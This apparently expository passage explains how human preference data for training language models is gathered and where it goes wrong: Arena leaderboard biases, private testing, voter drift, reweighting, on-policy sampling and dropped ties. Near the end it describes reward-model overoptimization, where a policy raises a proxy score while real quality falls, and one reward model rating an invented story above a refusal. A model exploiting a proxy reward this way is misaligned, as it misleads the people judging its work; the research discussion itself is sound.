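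The weights don't correct for differences between the people who vote and the people who will use the model. Suppose software developers cast 640 of the 800 votes on A and B and prefer A 70% of the time, while everyone else casts the other 160 and prefers A 20% of the time. A then gets 448 + 32 = 480 votes, which is the 60% in the table. If only 10% of the people who will use the model are developers, A's share among all users would be 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 25%. But every vote on this pair has the same weight of 1.25, so the weighted share is still 60%. The error is the same whether other people never visited the site or visited and left without voting.

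The rules for pairing models have changed several times. Under the policy that LMArena (now Arena) published in September 2025, models with higher or more uncertain scores were more likely to appear. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, typically gives public models equal chances but shows new and leading ones more often. In both versions, the company says that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever chances it sets. That is a fair claim about pairing, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing, but it doesn't cover who visits the site or what they ask.

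Reweighting can also fail when the site retires models while the questions are changing. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. One model, B, beat another, D, in 90% of battles on the first kind and only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 battles came mostly from the first kind of task and the next 1,000 mostly from the second. Withdrawing D halfway through produced a different final ranking from keeping it in. Reweighting cannot correct this, because D had no chance of being judged on the later questions. They also counted 205 of 243 public models that had almost stopped appearing by April 2025, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired.

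### Unequal exposure and private tests

*The Leaderboard Illusion* analyzes records of about two million battles between models from 42 providers. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site. The paper reports that, on each company's busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Over the whole period, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%.

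Arena replied that open models had 40.9% of the battles and that an early version of the audit had counted only the fully open-source ones. The audit's own shares for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so little disagreement remains about the numbers. Arena also said that the site shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

The argument over private testing concerns a second kind of selection, in which companies choose which results the public sees. A company could test several unreleased versions of a model under code names and publish only the score of the one it released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models. Each score contains some luck, so the highest of several scores is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good.

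To demonstrate that submitting several entries can raise a developer's best score, researchers submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Arena twice. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena responded that the confidence intervals overlap and that the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but reporting only the best entry still inflates the score, because it favors entries that scored high by chance. An interval of about 21 points either way implies a standard deviation of about 11, so reporting the better of two identical entries adds 6 points on average, and reporting the best of 27 would add about 21.

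The size of the effect in practice depends on the number of votes. In the audit's simulation, private testing raises the best score by 50 or 100 points, figures given for different numbers of versions. Arena objected that this result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. If 1,000 test votes overstate a score by 21 points and 9,000 new votes do not overstate it, the combined score is about 2 points too high. Arena now labels the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until they have collected enough votes after release.

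New votes from the same site do not remove a real difference between versions, though. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059. If such a gap persists in new votes, Arena's visitors prefer the first version. Arena considers it good that its tests help companies find their best models. Whether the chosen version is also best for other people depends on how closely their tastes and questions resemble the volunteers'.

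Singh and colleagues tried to measure how specific those questions are. They trained three copies of a language model with 7 billion parameters on the same amount of data, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Arena battles. They then used an AI judge to compare each copy's answers with Llama-3.1-8B's on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of these comparisons. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra Arena data brought no improvement. Arena rightly replied that an AI judge on 500 fixed prompts is not the live site. The experiment doesn't show how many places a company could gain in the ranking, but it suggests that training on one crowd's questions mostly helps a model answer more questions from the same crowd.

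Companies also have unequal access to volunteers' prompts. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt the site sends to that model, so companies with more models on the site collect more prompts. When researchers at Cohere entered three versions of a model instead of one, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

### Do the voters stay the same?

A ranking that pools votes from several years treats old and new votes as comparable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this on 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models that had not changed, such as dated versions and models with fixed public weights. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes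 both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The rise was still about 1.6 points a month after Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, subject and several measures of difficulty, which makes it less likely that harder questions caused it. The adjustments are rough because the researchers couldn't read the prompts, but unrecorded differences between prompts would have to be far larger than the recorded ones to explain the trend.

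A change in who voted cannot fully explain the rise. Among 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month within the same identifier. Newcomers were also harsher the later they arrived. The chance that their first recorded vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points for each later month of arrival, again for the same pair of models. It appears that regular voters raised their standards and that later arrivals brought higher standards with them. However, an identifier stands for a network address, which several people may share, and later arrivals may differ from earlier ones in other ways.

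Choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, although it had fallen in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes. This is reassuring for developers who train reward models on pairs, but less so for those who use "both are bad" as a label for unacceptable answers, because the same answer could count as acceptable in 2023 and unacceptable a year later. Chen and colleagues removed most of this drift by measuring, for each model, the monthly change on pairs that did not include it and subtracting that change from the model's own results. This cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

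Some voters also vote far more than others. The most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes in this sample. Excluding them hardly changed the trend, but on any question where frequent voters have unusual tastes, an unweighted average over votes is far from an average over people.

Some visitors may not care about their vote, and the share of real votes that are careless is unknown. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced a share of 55,000 votes on 64 models with random ones and recalculated the ranking. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th place and Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, while Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st.

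Random votes move every win rate towards 50%. If 10% of votes are random, a true win rate of 70% becomes 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%, which by itself should rarely change which of two models ranks higher. The jumps of five places probably happened because models in the middle of the table have similar scores and these three had few votes (together they appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons). The jumps are more a reason to distrust small differences in rank than a sign that the whole ranking is wrong.

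Careless votes are hard to filter out, because careful people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time, yet on most criteria they agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

### Judging answers to one's own question

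On Arena, the person who votes also wrote the prompt, which can confound the preference data even if every vote is careful. Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar illustrate this in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* with medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other people and also prefer more technical answers. Expertise is then a confounder because it affects both the text a person judges and the judgment.

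Suppose 20% of visitors are doctors. Whatever the question, doctors prefer a technical answer to a plain one 80% of the time, and other people prefer it 30% of the time. If doctors write 80% of the specialised medical questions, the technical answer wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70% of the votes on them. If doctors write 10% of the everyday health questions, it wins 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 35% of the votes on those. A reward model whose only input is the text will learn that specialised questions call for technical answers. If the site had assigned the questions to visitors at random, the technical answer would have won 40% of the votes on both kinds.

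Which of these numbers a developer needs depends on who will use the model and what they will ask. If the same kinds of people keep asking the same kinds of questions, 70% is the right average for specialised questions, despite the confounding. It becomes misleading when different kinds of people ask those questions. For example, when a patient copies a sentence from a hospital letter into a chatbot, the question is specialised, so the reward model will favour jargon, even though the patient has a 70% chance of preferring the plain answer.

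Recording who is a doctor would allow separate estimates for each group, but only if some patients also vote on specialised questions. Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar tested what happens as such votes become rare, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Its annotators judged answers to ordinary requests by helpfulness and answers to provocative requests by harmlessness, in separate parts of the dataset. Other researchers had added artificial labels for the missing combinations, so every pair of answers had a verdict on both criteria.

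Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar then built six training sets in which 50% to 100% of prompts were judged by the usual criterion for their type, which was harmlessness for provocative requests and helpfulness for ordinary ones. At 50%, the type of prompt does not predict the criterion, and at 100%, the opposite combinations never occur. They trained reward models that took the criterion as an input and tested them on new pairs.

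At 100%, the reward models did well on the usual combinations but were just under 55% accurate on the unusual ones, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on the unusual combinations improved as the training data included more of them. A reward model with a shared description of the text and a separate scoring part for each criterion did better than one that received the criterion as an extra input. Adding a penalty whenever a second network could predict the criterion from the shared description helped further, especially when the confounding was strong. But none of these designs solved the problem when there was no overlap. The experiment was also easier than a real site would be, because the reward models were given each judge's criterion, which Arena does not record.

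### Assigned prompts and recruited panels

Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar regard randomly assigning prompts and responses across a representative population as the gold standard, because people's tastes then don't affect which questions they judge. The assigned prompts in Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues' dataset, are a partial step toward this. When doctors and patients judge the same two answers and disagree, the difference must come from the people.

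People who are assigned a question that someone else wrote may not care about it, and they often can't tell whether the answer is correct. A patient can say which explanation of a heart drug is easier to read, but not which one gives the right dose. The developer also has to choose where the assigned prompts come from. Assigning questions from Arena's logs removes the confounding that arises when people choose their own prompts, but it keeps the volunteers' mix of topics.

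Researchers can reduce selection bias among raters by recruiting people instead of relying on volunteers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate their responses. They included samples of 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. For other countries, they set quotas so that those with the most active online workers would not dominate. An identifier links each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study of personalised training, describes this combination of ratings and profiles as rare.

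Kirk and colleagues report that PRISM's participants are disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all speak English. Even the two samples meant to match census data were somewhat skewed. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so differences in prompts could confound comparisons between people. To widen the range of topics, Kirk and colleagues asked everyone for two conversations on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. These instructions changed what people asked, but they also made controversial subjects more common in PRISM than in ordinary use. After the first round of answers, participants continued only with the model they had rated highest, so the later ratings cover only models they already preferred.

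A developer who knows how a sample differs from the population can reweight it. Each person counts in proportion to

share of their group in the population / share of their group in the sample.

In the earlier example, developers cast 80% of the votes on A and B but make up 10% of future users, so each of their votes counts 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. Everyone else's counts 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. The weighted share for A is then the correct 25%. The price is precision, because the result now depends mostly on 160 people. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted votes that would be as informative:

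(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 800² / 3,250 ≈ 197.

So 800 votes are worth about 197. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a larger study, combined recruitment with reweighting. Petrova and colleagues work at Prolific, which supplied the 23,404 British and American participants. Each participant talked to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns and then chose between them. The researchers estimated an overall score for each of 28 models, plus adjustments for age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and averaged the results, weighted by census shares.

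Age made the largest difference. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons over 55. If Arena's visitors are younger than the public, as seems likely for a site popular with AI enthusiasts, its ranking will partly reflect their age. Arena's public log doesn't include ages, so nobody can correct its votes for this.

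Reweighting also assumes that, within each group, the people who took part resemble those who didn't. Suppose the non-developers who visit a comparison site are mostly AI hobbyists, 20% of whom prefer A, while 50% of other non-developers would. If hobbyists are a negligible part of the population, the true share for A is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 52%, and the reweighted estimate of 25% is further from it than the original 60%. Paid panels have a milder version of this problem, since people who sign up for online studies may be more comfortable with technology than others their age. Petrova and colleagues also let participants choose their own topics, so the difference between age groups may partly reflect what each group asked about. Census shares are not always the right target either. A company that sells a programming assistant needs the shares among its customers, which may be closer to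 those of Arena's volunteers than to the census.

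## Choosing which responses people compare

After finding people and prompts, a developer has to choose which two responses each person will compare, and the method affects which responses have a realistic chance of being judged. The simplest method is to sample both from the policy being trained. Some developers instead take both from older or stronger models, or pair one of the policy's responses with another model's. Others sample several responses, score them with a reward model and keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring. A developer can also choose the pairs expected to provide the most information about people's preferences.

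### Measuring coverage

A response that the sampling policy writes with probability 0.001 has a 1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.2% chance of appearing in a single pair. The developer would need about 1,500 pairs on the same prompt for a 95% chance of seeing it, and many datasets have only one. But if the reward model scores that response one point above all the others, the best policy under the RLHF objective with β = 0.1 will write it 96% of the time. The trained model's answer to that prompt would then depend on a score that almost certainly no person had checked.

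Coverage measures how well the sampling policy's responses represent those of a target policy. The crudest version is the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for the same response, which here is 0.96 / 0.001 = 960. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, use a version that allows for learning about one text from another. Let φ(x, y) be a list of numbers that describe response y to prompt x, such as its length or tone. Let V(π) be the covariance matrix of these features among the responses that policy π writes to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The coverage of a target π* by a sampling policy π is then

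the smallest C for which V(π*) ≤ C × V(π).

The inequality means that the variance of any feature, or any weighted combination of features, is at most C times as large under the target policy as under the sampling policy. Lower values of C are better, and C is 1 if the two policies are the same.

Variance matters because a comparison reveals the value of a feature only if the two responses differ in it. Suppose 1% of the sampling policy's answers include a worked example, while half of the target policy's do. The variances are 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so C is about 25. About 2% of pairs from the sampling policy compare an answer that has an example with one that doesn't, while 50% of pairs from the target policy do. Coverage therefore quantifies what Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar call latent positivity. A combination of features may have some chance of being judged but still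 be so rare that the developer learns almost nothing about it.

### Fresh samples from the current policy

In 2024, several research groups reported that DPO works better when the policy keeps writing new responses during training. Guo and colleagues had an AI judge label each new batch, and Tajwar and colleagues recommended on-policy data even when the policy's own responses are mediocre. Kim and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. They assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, that the judge reports people's true preferences, and that every candidate policy has the form

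π(y | x) proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(θ · φ(x, y)),

where θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. The target policy is one of these candidates, and r is the distance between its weights and the current ones. In each round, the current policy writes two responses to each of n prompts, the judge picks the winners, and DPO fits new weights to that batch. The argument has three steps:

1. If the current weights are within r of the target's, the coverage is no worse than some number C(r), which falls to 1 as r falls to 0. It is never more than e^(2r).
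2. After training on the batch, the new squared distance is very likely to be at most a × C(r) / n, where a stands for constants and slowly growing terms.
3. The shorter distance lowers C(r) for the next batch, so the same number of pairs brings the weights even closer.

With invented values of a / n = 0.01, C(r) = e^(2r) and a starting distance of 3, the bounds develop like this:

| Round | Distance before | Coverage | Distance after |
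|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 0.11 |

The distance levels off near 0.11, the limit for batches of this size. If the developer collected all five batches from the starting policy, the coverage would stay at 403 and the same formula would give a distance of √(0.01 × 403 / 5) = 0.90. Reaching 0.11 that way would take more than 320 batches.

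Comparing two upper bounds doesn't prove that the second approach is worse, so Kim and colleagues also derive a lower bound. In the worst case, any method that sees only the starting policy's responses needs on the order of C / ε² pairs to get within ε of the target. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of R² / ε² and C × log(R / ε), where R is the largest starting distance. Poor initial coverage, meaning a large C, can raise both requirements, but its effect grows much more slowly with precision in on-policy DPO because C is multiplied by log(R / ε) instead of 1 / ε².

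This can start only if the batches are large enough. With a third as many pairs, the bound in the table after the first round would be 3.5, which is further away than the starting point. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting more judgments early in training, when coverage is poor, and again late in training, when precision matters.

The lower bound also allows responses to come from other sources. If a different model writes them, that model's coverage of the target matters instead of the starting policy's. A model that already writes answers like the target's may therefore be a better source than the policy in training, even though its responses are off-policy.

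The DPO loss gives another reason to keep sampling. It depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so raising the chosen response's log-ratio by 1 and lowering the rejected one's by 1 gives the same loss as lowering the chosen one's by 1 and the rejected one's by 3. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, note that training often lowers the probability of both responses. The lost probability can go to responses that nobody compared. If the developer samples again, those responses appear in the new pairs, where a judge can reject them.

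Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback and the reward model ArmoRM in place of human judges. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own. Llama's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, started at 32.0%. Three passes over a fixed set of pairs raised it to 41.3%, while three rounds of new pairs gave 39.8%, 43.2% and finally 45.4%.

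In a second test, Pythia-1.4B learned to write short summaries. Five rounds of fresh on-policy pairs kept improving it, whereas training five times on the first round's pairs stopped helping after the first pass. But the on-policy run received five times as many labels, so this test cannot show whether it did better because the responses were newer or because there were more of them.

### Pairs chosen for what they reveal

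Not every comparison is equally informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one choice gives about a feature's weight is

p × (1 − p) × d²,

where d is the difference between the two responses in that feature and p is the chance that people prefer the first one. If d is 1 and people are evenly split, this is 0.25. If 99% of them prefer the same response, it is 0.01. The best pairs therefore differ clearly in the feature but are about equally attractive overall.

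Kim and colleagues use a related idea, optimal experimental design, to remove the dependence on initial coverage. They construct a fixed distribution over prompts and responses that keeps uncertainty small for every response. In the earlier example, half of the answers drawn from this distribution would include a worked example, instead of 1%. Half of each batch comes from this distribution and half from the current policy. Under their assumptions, two rounds are then enough.

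They did not try this on a language model, and it would be hard to do. The construction requires a complete list of possible responses with known features, which does not exist for free text. It might also select odd texts that no policy would produce, and people's reactions to those may be weak evidence of how they would judge ordinary answers.

### When another model's answers work better

In *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), one version of Mistral-7B did significantly better on AlpacaEval after DPO on a much stronger model's responses than after DPO on its own. This version had learned to imitate good answers but had received little further training. For each UltraFeedback prompt, the researchers sampled five of its responses and used ArmoRM to select the best and the worst as a pair. They built the other set of pairs in the same way from the stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

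For models that had already been through full chat training, the advantage disappeared or reversed. These are the length-controlled win rates, in percent:

| Model in training | Pairs from its own responses | Pairs from Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.4 | 65.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 50.4 | 50.7 |

The choice of stronger model also matters. When Wang and colleagues replaced Qwen with Athene-70B, Gemma-2-9B reached only 57.2%.

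Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, studied how the answer changes during training. They trained three models for two rounds, each time using either UltraFeedback's existing responses, which come from a variety of models, or new responses from the model in training. An AI judge, PairRM, labelled every pair. The length-controlled win rates were:

| Source of pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
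|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Dataset | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own responses | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Dataset, then dataset | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Dataset, then own responses | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own responses, then dataset | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own responses, then own responses | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama always gained more from its own responses. Zephyr, a close relative of the Mistral model above, did best when it began with the dataset and then switched to its own responses, and the order made an 11-point difference. Phi-2 hardly improved with either source, so its results are weak evidence for any rule.

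AlpacaEval scores from different papers are not comparable. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct before further training, Kim and colleagues report 32.0%, Sun and colleagues report 24.6%, and Wang and colleagues report 22.6%. Matrenok and colleagues point out that AlpacaEval does not prescribe how to sample the answers, which can affect the result.

Sun and colleagues explain their results by proposing that a model first needs diverse responses and then, once it has learned more about the judge's preferences, needs good ones. To test this, they trained Zephyr on pairs of responses written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than the dataset's but less diverse. In the first round, Llama's pairs added 5.4 points, Zephyr's own 5.6 and the dataset's 12.7. In the second round, after Zephyr had been trained on the dataset, Llama's pairs added 8.6 points, Zephyr's own 12.5 and more of the dataset's 3.0.

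This seems to conflict with *InCo-DPO*, which attributes the success of Qwen's pairs with an undertrained Mistral model to their quality. Perhaps Qwen was so much stronger that quality outweighed diversity. Neither experiment varied quality or diversity while holding the other fixed, so they can't show which one explains the results.

Sun and colleagues suggest choosing between the model's own responses and the dataset's by having the judge compare them and using whichever wins more often. Before training, Llama's responses won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, and the rule correctly predicted the better source for each model in the first round. The rule failed after Zephyr had trained for a round on its own responses, when they won 58% of comparisons but the dataset's still helped more.

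Results from Matrenok and colleagues fit this rule fairly well. They trained a Llama 8B model on prompts from Magpie-Air, a dataset with responses from a stronger model, and measured the average ArmoRM score of the trained model's answers to new prompts. DPO reached 0.190 with the dataset's responses and at most 0.180 with responses sampled from the model before training. UltraFeedback's responses were worse than the model's own, and training on them gave a lower score (0.145) than training on the model's own (0.149).

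But higher-scoring responses don't always produce a better model. Qwen's responses also scored higher than Gemma-2-9B's (0.151 against 0.147) and still led to a worse one. Coverage could reconcile most of these findings. The pairs should resemble what the policy will write after training, which may differ from both its current answers and those of the strongest model available. A well-trained chat model is probably close to that target already. An undertrained one rarely writes a good answer, so pairs of its own responses mostly compare bad answers with each other. Another model's responses can then supply good answers until the policy writes them itself. This is a conjecture, since none of these experiments measured coverage.

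Some methods combine the two sources. Wang and colleagues had Qwen generate the first few tokens of each response and the model in training generate the rest. For Gemma-2-9B, this raised the average ArmoRM score of the responses from 0.147 to 0.150, nearly matching Qwen's own responses, and Gemma assigned them almost as high a probability as its own. Gemma's win rate after DPO rose from 68.4% to 71.9%, and Llama's from 48.1% to 50.6%. Part of the gain may come from tuning, because they searched for training settings for the new method but used settings from earlier work for the on-policy runs.

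One example also illustrates the risk of relying on a reward model. When prompted for a specific event, the model declined to give one. When Qwen supplied the opening words "A few years ago", the model described an event in detail, and the reward model gave this response a higher score. A person might have preferred the refusal to an invented story.

### Best against worst

Selecting the best and worst of several responses gives each pair a clear winner, but it nearly removes average responses from the data. If a developer samples six responses, a response at the median of the score distribution has a 2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 6% chance of being the best or worst. Its chance of being included would be 33% if the pair were chosen at random from the six. A response at the top or bottom of the distribution is always included.

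Matrenok and colleagues compared random pairs with best-against-worst pairs, using six responses per prompt from the model before training. For DPO with the Llama model on Magpie-Air, random pairs raised the ArmoRM score from 0.152 to 0.180, and best-against-worst pairs raised it to 0.176. They tested two models, each with and without an extra round of imitation training. After a correction for length, random pairs scored higher in all four comparisons on Magpie-Air and lower in all four on UltraFeedback. Many of the differences are small, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training runs and measure how much results vary by chance.

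The results may be mixed because some responses score highest for being good and others because the reward model overrates them. Selecting the highest-scoring responses then concentrates the reward model's errors in the training data. This experiment could not detect such errors, because ArmoRM selected the pairs, labelled them and scored the trained model. Human judges could correct some labels, but they would still see only the pairs that the reward model selected.

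### How the rest of the query affects the result

Some applications show more than two responses at once, for example when a customer service agent picks one of several drafts. Developers usually fit reward models to these choices by assuming that people choose each response with a probability proportional to exp(score). Under this assumption, adding another response never changes the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two others, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

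*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that the choice of responses to compare can make a reward model favor the less popular kind of answer. Suppose 60% of people like one kind of answer, 40% like another, and each query contains two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The 60% split evenly between the two popular answers, so the three answers get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the less popular kind ln(0.4 / 0.3) = 0.29 points higher. If each query had contained one answer of each kind, the popular kind would have scored ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 points higher.

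They reproduced the error with a real reward model and the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, prompted to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. It chose one of its own answers in about 70% of cases, whether the query contained two responses or four. A reward model trained on queries with one answer from each model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. When the queries instead had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, the reward model's accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

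This happens because GPT-3.5's single answer won 30% of the queries, while each of GPT-4's three won only about 23%. Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting such queries into pairs might be more robust. However, splitting doesn't help if the developer knows only each person's favourite and counts it as beating every other response. Out of 100 queries, GPT-3.5's answer would beat all three GPT-4 answers in 30, for 90 wins. A GPT-4 answer would beat GPT-3.5's in the other 70, so GPT-3.5 would still win 90 of the 160 contests between the two models, or 56%. If people ranked all four responses, GPT-4's answers would win 210 of 300 such contests, which is the correct 70%.

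A good sampling policy can make this problem worse because it produces more answers of the kind people like, and these answers then compete with each other. If each query has four responses and, on average, 80% of them are of the popular kind, the theorem in *RLHF and IIA* implies that the reward model will favour the less popular kind unless more than 66% of people prefer the popular one. With two responses per query, the threshold is 50% however often the policy produces each kind, so reward models and DPO avoid this particular error.

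### Dropping ties

Even with pairs, a developer can distort the result by discarding ties. Suppose that of 100 people comparing responses A and B, 30 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 call it a tie. Without the ties, A's share is 30 / 40 = 75%. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives (30 + 30) / 100 = 60%. The Bradley-Terry model converts these shares into leads of 1.10 and 0.41 points, respectively. In training with β = 0.1, the first lead would multiply the odds of A over B by about 59,000, and the second by about 58.

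Dropping ties selects on the outcome, so the data are missing not at random (MNAR). Among people with a preference, 75% did choose A, but that figure exaggerates how much better A is for everyone.

Dropping ties cannot change which response is ahead within a single pair, but it can change the order of responses that people compared with a common opponent. If a third response, C, beats B by 70 votes to 30 with no ties, it leads B by 0.85 points. A then ranks above C if the ties between A and B are dropped, but below C if they are split.

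Splitting the ties also assumes that the undecided people would divide evenly if they had to choose. Treating a tie as a third outcome avoids this assumption, but the developer then has to model how similar two responses must be before people call them equal.

The number of ties depends on how the developer chose the pairs. Two samples from the same policy become more alike as its answers become less varied, so a developer who drops ties may lose more judgments with each on-policy round. Best-against-worst selection should produce fewer ties, but it gives the reward model fewer examples of responses that people like equally well.

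## Noticing when judgments no longer fit the model, and collecting new ones

Each training update changes which responses the policy generates, so preference pairs sampled from it represent its outputs only for a while. An old pair still accurately records someone's choice, but the policy may no longer generate either response.

The reward model scores whatever the policy writes, even answers unlike any that people compared, such as the 800-word ones in the earlier length example. This can lead to overoptimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while people's actual preference stalls or falls.

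### Experiments with a gold reward model

Tracking overoptimization with human judges takes many votes, because the developer has to measure people's preferences repeatedly during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by replacing the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then trained a policy against a proxy and measured the policy's gold score during training.

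The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy's score kept climbing. With d as the square root of KL(π, π₀), the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d × (a − b × log d),

where a and b depend on the proxy and its training data. The peak comes at log d = a/b − 1. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score reaches 1.8 at d = 4.5 and is back at zero by d = 12.2. A similar formula fitted best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks one. Gao and colleagues chose that formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

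They attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the proxy's training data, such as over-long answers. More comparisons helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than guessing. A KL penalty only made training stop earlier on the same curve, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Because the set-up uses a gold reward model, it also cannot show errors that arise where people's recorded choices differ from what they want.

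*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Dropping the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much additional labels help. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons on prompts from Arena. The highest gold score achievable with a proxy grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that law held exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by only 40%. The KL distance that a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. One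 fixed policy wrote all the responses, so the result describes the value of labelling more responses from the same policy. Aouad and colleagues leave the study of collection that adapts to earlier results for future work.

Overoptimization isn't inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small policy on tasks with known answers and compared the reward with the truth on all 25,600 responses in each run. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat. This check is easy with an answer key, but for open-ended questions the developer needs people to judge the responses, or a cheaper way to tell when people should check them.

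### What to watch during training

The most direct check is to have people compare answers from different stages of training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers did this with several snapshots of a policy. People preferred the later snapshots, but their ratings did not match the reward model's predictions. The shift in the policy's responses explained a significant part of the mismatch.

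A cheaper check is to compare the scores of the policy's current answers with those of the answers in the training pairs. The Anthropic researchers found that their policy's harmlessness scores were at the upper end of the range in the training data, while its helpfulness scores were well within the range. Many of their earlier policies had recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. This happened because annotators had picked the more harmful of two responses to probe for weaknesses, so the data contained little about what an excellent answer to a harmful request looks like.

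Falling accuracy on fresh pairs is harder to interpret, because a better policy also produces pairs that are harder to judge. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta held out 1,000 pairs from every batch of labels. The helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs they marked "significantly better" and 54.7% of those they marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". Anthropic's final reward model, trained on data from all stages, was right on 74% of test pairs from the earliest policies and 67% of those from the latest.

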